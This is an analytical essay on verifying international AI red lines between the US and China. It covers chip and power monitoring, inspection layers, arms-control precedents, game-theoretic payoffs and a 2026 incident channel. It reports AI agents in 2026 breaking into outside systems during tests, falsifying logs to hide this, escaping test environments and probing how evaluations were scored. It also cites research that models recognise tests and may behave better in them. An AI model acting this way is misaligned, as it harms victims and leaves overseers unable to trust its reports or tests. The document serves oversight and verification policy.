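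The trade-off between verification and secrecy is weaker for nuclear test bans than for limits on most weapons. A seismometer in Norway can detect a distant explosion but reveals almost nothing about nearby air defences, which is partly why Russia can host 32 of the monitoring network's facilities while it is on bad terms with the West. Visits to a test site are more sensitive, and the Soviet Union's objection to them in 1963 reflected a real security risk, though it was also an excuse. For biological weapons the trade-off is severe, because inspectors would have to look inside vaccine plants and defence laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that the proposed visits would put American defence and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats.

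Governments can sometimes ease the trade-off by designing narrower inspections. For example, inspectors of Soviet missiles used neutron measurements to learn one fact about a warhead without seeing its design. Countries can also begin where secrets matter less. All the strongest nuclear monitoring systems grew out of weaker ones. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of their long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher.

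## Detecting a breach of an AI prohibition

A nuclear test produces tremors that other countries can detect, but an AI system produces no comparable signal. Other governments can count chips, spot large data centres and infer that someone is training a large model. They cannot see a finished model, what its developer does with it in private, or what instructions it has received. How easily a state could cheat on an AI prohibition depends on which of these things the prohibition covers.

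### What outsiders can see

Advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain, so Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Sales records give a rough count of the chips a country has bought, but this count covers less of China's supply as it makes more of its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese firms were ordering few of the best Nvidia chips they could license because they were trying to build their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in data centres abroad, which a count of chips inside China would miss. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this on 16 November.

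Power use is the other visible sign, but it depends on the size of the training run. The table assumes a 90-day run on Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can do at most about 10^15 FLOP per second, though real runs get perhaps a third of that, and needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling.

| Size of training run, in FLOP | Chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 390 | 0.5 megawatts |
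| 10^25 | 3,900 | 5 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 39,000 | 54 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 390,000 | 540 megawatts |

The largest run would use about half the output of a big nuclear reactor, which is hard to hide from satellites or the local grid. The smallest would use about as much power as 450 American homes. The strict cap of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty would therefore be much harder to police than a loose one. Newer chips do more computing per watt, which makes runs of every size easier to hide.

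A developer could also split a large training run between several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that large legal runs would stay in a few big data centres, but that a state breaking a ban would spread its runs out. Their example is sites with 5,000 chips, each of which would need about 7 megawatts on the assumptions above.

Once training ends, there is little to observe. The finished model can fit on a portable drive, and copying it leaves the original in place. A developer's internal use of the model is just as hard to see. It is hardest to tell whether anyone ordered a model to carry out an attack, because the attack can look the same to the victim either way. Even the developer's records may be unreliable. According to VOA, citing Reuters, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

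### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

In 2026, models from four American developers broke into other organisations' systems during tests or training. Counting chips would not have revealed any of these incidents, because the developers were entitled to run their own models in their own data centres and were doing so.

In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from documents that the government tabled in parliament. The intrusion happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs, and emailed Services Australia, the agency that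 administers Medicare, on 10 September.

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May, according to bzh.life's Ukrainian-language report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*.

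| Incident | Date of act | Developer knew | Outsiders learned | Who brought it to light | Delay from act to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Google, three companies | May | Unclear | By late September | Unclear | Under five months |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September (agency), 24 September (public) | OpenAI's review | 83 days (agency), 97 days (public) |
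| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | Five days from the start |

Meta had also disclosed a test incident by late September, but its dates are unclear. The bzh.life report calls Google's case the first known of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest breach came before it. Outsiders did not learn of these events in the order they happened.

OpenAI took 83 days to warn Services Australia. For up to 54 of those days it did not know what its agent had done, and for at least 29 it knew but had not told the agency. Its warning email then sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

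Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first and disclosed it four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, according to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. Much of the difference between the two cases is probably that hundreds of agents attacking a technology company are easier to notice than one agent reading files on an old statistics server.

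OpenAI also changed its account of the Medicare breach. In its September email, it reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In a public statement 18 days later, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Both times, it said the model had not reached individual patients' records.

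The Australian government's early information was also incomplete. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agents' contact with three other government sites as apparently normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and had tried and failed to get past access controls at the national health statistics institute.

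Governments may also have reasons to keep a breach quiet. The head of information security at Services Australia told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree that nothing would be published unless both sides consented. In a treaty between rivals, a victim might stay silent because announcing a breach would reveal a weakness in its defences.

These cases are a minimum count, because the table cannot include undiscovered intrusions. They also come from companies that were willing to search their own records and publish at least some of what they found, whereas a government that ordered a similar intrusion would do neither.

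### Which test lines are easiest to check

The table ranks the five test lines, placing those where outsiders could spot a breach while it is under way above those where they would learn of it from the damage. The ranking assumes that states could set up at least basic inspections of data centres.

| Test line, most detectable first | First sign that outsiders might get | What would stay in doubt |
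|---|---|---|
| Training or self-improvement beyond a limit | Chips and power, during a large run | Self-improvement that needs little extra computing |
| Autonomous attack on infrastructure | Damage or a service failure | Whether an AI system did it, and whether anyone ordered it |
| Self-copying outside human control | Unexplained traffic, stolen or rented computing | Copies that stay inactive |
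| Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | A public model's answers in tests | Internal models, private use and downloaded copies |
| AI decision to use nuclear weapons | Probably none before use | Almost everything |

Without inspections, a breach of the second line would be easier to detect than a breach of the first. A failed power grid is obvious to everyone, but nobody outside a data centre can currently measure a training run with confidence. The first line also covers one act that is fairly easy to detect and another that is harder, because a company whose models write better training software may use no more computing than before.

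A copy of a model needs computing power, and the machine's owner or a cloud company might notice it being used. Help with weapons leaves fewer traces because it is just text. The developer can search its own servers for dangerous requests, but nobody can search conversations with a model that runs on a private computer.

The line on nuclear launch comes last because it concerns a few pieces of software inside a state's most secret system. A computer that recommends a launch and one that orders it could look identical from outside. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent summarised this as no major military operation without a person involved. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work in practice.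 Inspection would not help much, because a government that showed rivals its launch procedures might also show them how to disable its weapons.

This order is close to the reverse of the order of salience, in which the nuclear line came first and the training limit last.

### How states could check data centres

Most verification proposals focus on large-scale computing, so they fit the training limit best. In the simplest method that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. States could begin this immediately, and it need not reveal what the chips compute, but rival states would have to let inspectors into their data centres.

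A second method locates each chip by timing its replies to messages from servers at known points. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 750 kilometres away. This would reveal only a general area. Each chip also proves its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could reply from a machine elsewhere. The method would need better protection against tampering, and probably new chips or an added processor.

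Inspectors also need to know what the chips are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, divides this task into four checks. Inspectors would confirm that a developer produced its declared models in the way it claims, and that those models have the properties the rules require. They would also confirm that the known data centres have no unexplained computing time, and that nobody has secret data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

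The third check works like an audit, so the size of the breach it can detect depends on its precision. On the earlier assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could do about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the inspectors' estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent, the developer could hide about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is too little to break a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but it is 13 times MIRI's cap of 10^24. To rule out a hidden run at MIRI's cap, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.4 per cent of the computing.

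They could test the developer's records by running some of the declared work again. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors rerun n randomly chosen pieces, the chance that they hit at least one false piece is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 per cent of the records were false, inspectors who reran 60 pieces would find a false one about 95 per cent of the time, but only about 21 per cent of the time if 0.4 per cent were false. This assumes that inspectors recognise a false piece when they rerun it, but a developer might design code and data to look right, and honest computations can also vary slightly when repeated.

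Baker and colleagues combine such methods into six layers and argue that each layer, if states built it fully, could verify compliance on its own. The table lists general ways to evade each layer.

| Layer | What it would catch | What would weaken it | Cost in secrecy | State today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Work that differs from what the developer declared | Tampering, or a chip supplier that one side distrusts | Chips record traces of code and data | Basic versions are common, but not secure enough |
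| Taps on the links between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Disguised work, or a compromised tap | Taps intercept data in transit | Needs new devices and analysis |
| Physical sensors, such as power meters, with reruns | Missing computing time and false records | Records built to pass a rerun | Samples of work go to a shared, secure cluster | Needs research, sensors and clusters |
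| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about | A small, loyal team | Staff may reveal unrelated secrets | Ready to set up |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | People who lie well | Questions may stray into other work | Ready to set up |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites as well as declared ones | Good counter-intelligence | States give up secrets unwillingly | In use for other purposes |

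The second and third layers could work with existing chips, while the first might require states to replace their chips. To limit the loss of secrets, Baker and colleagues propose that a secure computer compare the data with the declared work and report only whether they match. Both sides would have to trust that computer, so it would need to be in a building that neither could secretly alter. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could slow innovation and concentrate power, and they suggest that any device able to switch chips off should act only with the approval of several parties.

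Scher and Thiergart describe limiting the connections around small groups of chips as a cheaper alternative to watching every computation. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it but only a narrow link to the outside. This link would carry enough data to answer users' questions but too little to join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the hardware but not to the code. However, the limit would not prevent anyone from training a model small enough for 128 chips.

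According to a 2024 estimate, one version of a secure device that attaches to existing chips and could check their memory against the declared work might take less than two years to design and test. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed suitable network taps, trusted clusters and tamper-proof enclosures among the things states would have to develop or find. They expect that states will probably be able to get around the hardware layers of verification until that work has made substantial progress.

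For now, an agreement would have to rely mostly on people to reveal breaches. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 15 per cent chance of exposing a breach, the combined chance would be about 39 per cent. By the earlier inequality, that is enough to deter a state that would lose four times what it gained. But the chances may not be independent, because a security service that keeps one engineer from talking can probably keep the others quiet too, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did for many years.

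Detection methods that rely on people are also the only ones that can find many of the breaches that don't involve large-scale computing. Network taps in a data centre cannot reveal whether a general has given a computer authority over missiles, but an officer who objects could. Most officers who reported it would face severe punishment, and in a secret programme they might have nobody safe to tell.

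### Why a passed test is weak evidence

To check compliance with red lines on what AI systems do, inspectors would have to test the models. Scher and Thiergart suggest that rivals could run the tests in a protected part of a chip that allows only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. Inspectors could then compare the tested model's files with those of the model in everyday use, so that a state could not substitute a harmless model. These protections may not withstand a well-resourced government, and even perfect security would not settle what the test measures.

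Many models can recognise tests, and they may behave better in them than elsewhere. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

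Suppose inspectors think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model would cross a line. If a test catches 90 per cent of such models, a pass would reduce that chance to about 2.4 per cent. But if such models recognise three tests out of four and behave well in those, the test would catch only 22.5 per cent of them, and a pass would reduce the chance only to about 16 per cent.

A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave differently, and testers can make their scenarios more realistic. But a state could still train a model to pass a treaty's tests, especially if the tests were public. Realistic tests also carry risks. A test of autonomous hacking is most convincing when it resembles the real internet, but several of the 2026 incidents began when models in tests reached real systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its August 2026 investigation that the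 agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

A failed test is still informative, so testing is better suited to a rule that blocks a release after a failure than to one that certifies compliance after a pass.

### The US-China incident channel

Governments that cannot observe a breach may still agree to tell each other about one. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on AI, which it calls "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

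Those gaps were still open in November. Bessent described a direct channel for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would trigger it or what should follow an alert. Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover tests before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither. His remarks did not make clear whether the channel was operating, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

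After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not explain what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

If an OpenAI agent had entered a Chinese statistics portal in 2026 as one entered Australia's, a rule triggered by unauthorised access would have required Washington to call Beijing. A rule triggered by serious physical or economic harm would not have, because the Australian government rated the incident there as low in impact. Even under the access rule, Washington could not have called until it knew about the intrusion. Paul Triolo, the consultant who proposed the access trigger, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

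A breach needs to be explained quickly because the victim may otherwise draw its own conclusions. EconoTimes cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in which Christopher LaRoche warned that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical event for an attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and thought that any incident affecting nuclear command should be reported to both leaders quickly. In July, the attack on Hugging Face was public for four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source. If a similar gap followed an attack on a Chinese network, an American official could truthfully say only that the government did not know who was responsible, and Beijing might not believe it.

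A channel can reduce the danger of such a misunderstanding, but governments cannot use it to verify compliance, because each one chooses what to report. A government that deliberately crossed a line would have no reason to report it.

### Counting chips and requiring reports

Optimists reply that verification does not require monitoring everything. Baker and colleagues argue that training and mass use of the most capable models take thousands of chips for months, and that states can count these chips without intruding on smaller activities. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, and conclude that states could become confident in verification if research progresses. Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful, because they think inspectors with enough physical access could often substitute for technology that does not yet exist.

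The argument is strong for large training runs but weaker for the other lines, because the incidents of 2026 involved models that already existed. Counting chips might limit the number of dangerous models, but it cannot detect one of them entering a Medicare server.

Reporting duties could cover some of that gap. OpenAI had records of the Medicare breach and found them once it looked. Press reports in September described a schedule under which OpenAI would publish incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days, and those needing minor investigation within twelve. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have published a notice by 20 or 28 August, two or three weeks before the email. The schedule would not have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI did not know about the breach, so a useful rule would also have to require companies to search their records regularly.

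Australia plans to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of the year and to pass it in early 2027. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, complained that OpenAI's report was not timely, complete or addressed to the right people, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. OpenAI accepted much of the criticism and apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and the company conceded there that it had handled the incident badly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

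A company that weighs only penalties will report a breach only if the penalty for reporting it is less than the penalty for hiding it multiplied by the probability that outsiders would uncover it. If outsiders would uncover one hidden breach in five, the penalty for hiding must be more than five times the penalty for reporting. Governments could achieve this by punishing promptly reported breaches lightly, though this would also do less to deter carelessness.

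The difficulty is greater between states, because the government that collects the reports could itself have something to hide. A duty to report would still give rivals something definite to check. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make refusing to cooperate with verification a violation in itself. Drafters could treat a missing or late report the same way. A foreign government might never establish what an agent had been told to do, but it could show that a notice due on 28 August arrived on 10 September.

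## The cost of compliance and the interest rivals share

States may keep to a line that outsiders can barely check if they gain little by crossing it. Writers on red lines often fail to distinguish two reasons why that might be so. A state may have little use for what it gives up, or rivals may share an interest in the line because both would be worse off if it fell. The bans on nuclear weapons on the seabed and the moon require states to give up little that they want. The Cold War ceilings on nuclear launchers required a greater sacrifice, because generals on both sides wanted more missiles, but each government preferred a ceiling to an unlimited race.

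A government that obeys a red line because it gives up little by doing so will reconsider when it finds a use for what is forbidden. If it is instead giving up something valuable because it shares an interest with a rival, it will reconsider when it stops trusting the rival to comply.

### Gas, blinding lasers and landmines

Neither side used gas on Europe's battlefields in the Second World War, partly because it offered little against a prepared enemy. Britain had handed out tens of millions of gas masks before the war began, and troops attacking behind a gas cloud would have had to fight in masks themselves. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military planners to consider gas attacks on German cities. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate with gas and gas would slow the Allied armies in Normandy.

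The Allies therefore gave up fairly little by holding back, and both sides had reason to fear an exchange. Germany held back partly because its experts wrongly believed that the Allies had also discovered nerve agents, which are far deadlier than the older gases. In fact, only Germany had them. A state holds back because of what it believes the consequences will be, even when that belief is wrong.

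Victims who could not retaliate in kind had much less protection. Japan used gas repeatedly against Chinese troops during the same war and hardly at all against Americans. In the 1980s Iraq, which had joined the 1925 ban decades earlier, used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran, and in March 1988 its aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of civilians.

Even so, states later widened the ban. Many governments had accepted the 1925 ban while reserving the right to retaliate with gas, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, forbids even possessing chemical weapons. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their ageing stocks, which were expensive to guard and added little to their nuclear forces. Iraq's use of gas had also shown them what a smaller state could do with it. The great powers had less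 to lose by giving up gas than in 1925, and more reason to keep it from others.

States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had regularly used them in war. A Chinese company was already advertising one, and the US Army was developing its own until the Pentagon cancelled it that October. Armies gave up little, because they could still use lasers to aim weapons and measure distances, even if one of these accidentally blinded someone. Governments also had reason to fear a portable weapon that could blind their own pilots. No army has yet badly needed such a weapon, so the ban has not faced a severe test.

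Landmines were harder to give up. Most countries joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out. The United States wanted to keep mines to defend South Korea. A minefield protects a border whether or not the country on the other side has mines, so a frontline state gains little when its rival gives them up. The main argument for the ban was the harm mines do to civilians, which was enough for states that expected no invasion. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, moved to leave the treaty because obeying it had become riskier for them.

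### An example with invented payoffs

In this example, two rival states have agreed to a limit on AI training, and each must decide whether to keep it. The table shows invented values for one state, where higher is better. Each state that breaks the limit has a chance q of losing control of its system, which lowers the value for both states by 10.

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival breaks the limit |
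|---|---|---|
| State keeps the limit | 4 | 1 if all goes well, −10 if control is lost |
| State breaks the limit | 5 if all goes well, −10 if control is lost | 2 if all goes well, −10 if control is lost |

A state that breaks the limit alone can expect

5(1 − q) − 10q = 5 − 15q

Breaking the limit alone is worth more than 4 only while q is below one fifteenth, or about 7 per cent. At a q of 2 per cent it is worth 4.7, and the state is tempted. At 20 per cent it is worth 2, and the state would keep the limit even without inspectors, because it would expect cheating to hurt it.

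If the rival has broken the limit, a state that holds back has an expected payoff of 1 − 11q. If it joins in, the combined risk of disaster from the two breaches is 2q − q², and its expected payoff is 2 − 12(2q − q²). Joining in is better while q is below one twelfth, or about 8 per cent. When both states estimate q at below 7 per cent, each does better by breaking the limit whatever the other does. But if q is 2 per cent and both break the limit, each can expect about 1.5, compared with 4 if both had kept to it.

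Disagreement about q can cause a race even when one state would have preferred restraint. Suppose state A puts the risk at 2 per cent and state B at 8 per cent. B wants to keep the limit as long as A does, since breaking it alone is worth only 3.8 to B. But A expects 4.7 from breaking it and goes ahead. B then does slightly better by joining in than by watching, so both race. Each can now expect about 1.5 by A's estimate and about 0.2 by B's, both worse than mutual restraint. B might even race without waiting for A if it were fairly sure that A saw little danger.

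The prize and the size of the disaster matter as much as q. If winning alone is worth W and losing control costs L, breaking alone beats restraint while

q < (W − 4) / (W + L)

With W at 20 and L still at 10, a state would take the gamble at any risk up to 53 per cent. With W at 5 and L at 100, it would accept a risk of no more than 1 per cent. Two governments could therefore agree on the risk and still choose differently if one of them thinks that coming second would be ruinous or that a loss of control could be contained.

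Real governments also deal with each other repeatedly, and expecting future dealings makes restraint easier. In the example, leaders count a loss to the whole country as their own, but real leaders don't always do so.

### How the two governments described the race in 2026

American leaders have mostly described an enormous prize and a small risk. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that on 14 September President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that he called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax the same day. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushed rules would cause the United States to lose the race, and Senator Ted Cruz said that if there must be killer robots, he would rather they were American. In the example, these views correspond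 to a large W and a q near zero, which would make almost any limit on training look foolish.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave a different reason. According to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he said that China had already rejected a slower pace, and that the United States neither trusted China nor had any means of checking on it. His argument concerns what the rival would do, so it works even for someone who thinks q is fairly high. Alvin Wang Graylin, a former technology executive, disputes the premise. In Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he said that one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries is the belief that China would not slow down if the United States did.

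When Chinese officials objected to slowing AI progress in 2026, they were responding to calls from American company leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, not to an offer of mutual restraint from Washington. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Amodei had also urged democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible, and Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, concluded that his real aim was to hold back China's AI. Its editorial added that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control, Mint reported.

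Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" in June, and in Shenzhen on 19 November he called on China and the United States to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a commentary in India's The Tribune, observed that Beijing takes the high ground when it talks about governance "while conceding nothing on capability".

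Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese leaders do not see AI as an existential threat. American companies already use AI to build better AI, which raises fears of a feedback loop that people cannot control. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have less computing power and see such a loop as a long way off. Beijing worries more about AI helping to start a mass movement against the Communist Party, according to The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* If Chan is right, each government could endorse "human control" while fearing different events.

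On 24 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments seemed to agree on doing very little. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But the visit ended with an agreement to set up the incident channel.

### Loss of control as a common enemy

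Some advocates of cooperation accept the race but argue that one danger falls outside it. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026), Mark Beall, a former head of AI strategy at the Pentagon, proposed a "competition floor." The United States would compete as hard as it could above the floor, with tighter export controls, while coordinating with China below it on AI weapons and runaway systems. Beall argued that a threat from a Chinese company's AI also endangers Beijing, so the two governments can cooperate against it even without trust.

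Two weeks earlier Beall had made the case in China with two other American policy specialists. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) described loss of control as a risk that neither country can manage alone and insisted that common cause against it "is not a concession". Thomas Greminger, a Swiss diplomat, reached a similar conclusion in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). He thinks seeing the same threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate, as it was for the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation.

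A rogue system could harm both countries, so L is shared. But the argument gives a government a reason to accept a costly limit only if it also thinks q is high enough. The Standard's *Guardrails for the machine age*, a Hong Kong editorial, cites Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the risk of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. That is above the 7 per cent in the example, though his figure covers a decade of AI development rather than a single broken limit. A leader who shared his estimate would have a reason to hold back, unlike one who called the danger a hoax.

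AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that the United States and China share an interest in human survival, but that their interests diverge over relative gains and the distribution of power in the many outcomes between disaster and abundance. Most decisions about AI concern those outcomes. For example, a training run that will probably lead to a better product and a small strategic advantage will seldom look like a threat to human survival.

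Some observers doubt that China wants the talks for safety at all. *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (Tech Times, 2026) cites Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in the Biden White House. He said that in earlier talks the Chinese side was not interested in negotiating in good faith on shared risks, because its first priority was catching up. Beall blames the failure of the 2024 talks on a lack of American leverage. But he also reports that his Chinese contacts complained about export controls before they asked to talk about managing risk, which fits McGuire's view that Beijing wants something in return.

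The American interest is also conditional. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that Washington could pursue AI talks with Beijing "because we are in the lead". A shared interest that depends on one side being ahead may not last if the gap closes, just as the limits on missile defences ended once American priorities changed.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, considers what happens if either country thinks the other is close to superintelligence, and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In the example, resilience would raise the payoff of 1 that a state gets when it holds back and its rival races successfully. If that payoff rose to 2, a state would have no reason to follow its rival over the line, whatever the value of q, though it might still be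 tempted to go first.

### What each test line would cost

The table applies the two conditions to the five test lines.

| Test line | What a state would give up | What both would risk if the line fell |
|---|---|---|
| AI decision to use nuclear weapons | Very little, since people hold launch authority now | A nuclear war that neither leader chose |
| Self-copying outside human control | Little, apart from cyber weapons that spread themselves | Systems loose in both countries' networks |
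| Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Some freedom to release open models | Attacks by terrorists or small groups |
| Autonomous attack on infrastructure | Some speed and secrecy in cyber operations | Damage at home, or retaliation for an attack nobody ordered |
| Training or self-improvement beyond a limit | A lead, or the chance to catch up | Control of the most capable systems |

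The nuclear line is the only one where states give up little by complying and the danger of a breach is obvious to both governments. A state that let a computer launch its missiles would mainly endanger itself, so it matters less that a breach would be hard to detect. Still, a government that fears an attack could kill its leaders has some reason to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that purpose, though by most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker.

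A wider version of this line would be harder to comply with. The Straits Times reported that Bessent, describing the Shenzhen understanding, said keeping a person involved in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition". That is true of nuclear launches but less so of ordinary warfare. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. No written statement after the talks included the understanding. A Czech report, Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems. The American side has not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each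 strike. Approving a whole operation would be an easy requirement to accept, but confirming each strike could slow an army down.

No government gains much from an AI system that escapes its owner, so governments should also lose little by accepting a ban on self-copying. The exception is offensive software, because an attacker may want a weapon that spreads by itself. But the attacker also has reason to fear that the weapon will reach its own country. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and disrupted some in Russia.

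Governments have already renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty, so the red line on AI help with these weapons would mostly restrict AI companies. China promotes cheap open models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, while most leading American models are closed. Strict rules on release would therefore burden Chinese firms more, at least until American companies publish more open models, as Bessent has said they should.

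The fourth line is harder to agree on because cyberattacks have military value. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* accepts that both countries want AI systems to act as their makers intend, but notes that many other dangerous uses, such as finding unknown software flaws, are also useful to armies and spies. The test line avoids some of this conflict because it forbids autonomous attacks and leaves states free to use AI in attacks that people order. Armed forces would accept this more easily than a full ban on attacking hospitals and power grids, but it would protect those targets less.

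The limit on training and self-improvement would require the greatest sacrifice, and the two governments fear opposite outcomes from it. A single ceiling for everyone could let the country that was behind catch up, which fits American fears of losing the race. Slowing all developers by the same proportion would keep the leader ahead, which fits Chinese complaints about containment. A negotiator might find a mixture of the two that both governments could accept, but only if both thought avoiding the danger was worth the sacrifice.

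### Why the estimates stay apart

Sharing evidence is the obvious way to bring two estimates of q closer together. Bessent wants the new dialogue to include exchanges on model testing, which could help, though he warned on 10 November that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, wanted the two sides to share their concerns about loss of control and then discuss slowing development.

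Each side has reason to distrust the other's warnings, because a country gains ground if its warnings persuade a rival to slow down. Chinese commentators accuse American companies of exaggerating the danger for that purpose. Representative Kat Cammack, a Republican from Florida, makes the opposite charge, that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". A government should find tests it runs on its own models more convincing than a rival's report, so agreeing on test methods may do more good than exchanging results.

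Estimates of the risk can still change quickly. Trump called the danger a hoax in September, but on 20 November he told reporters that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails for that reason, according to KJZZ. He had not accepted limits on the race. In Shenzhen that week he called the technology "almost completely good" and opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it. Such remarks are aimed at voters and rivals, so they are a poor measure of what a president believes. But a government that publicly acknowledges some risk can at least discuss how large it is.

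## Binding private developers through agreements between states

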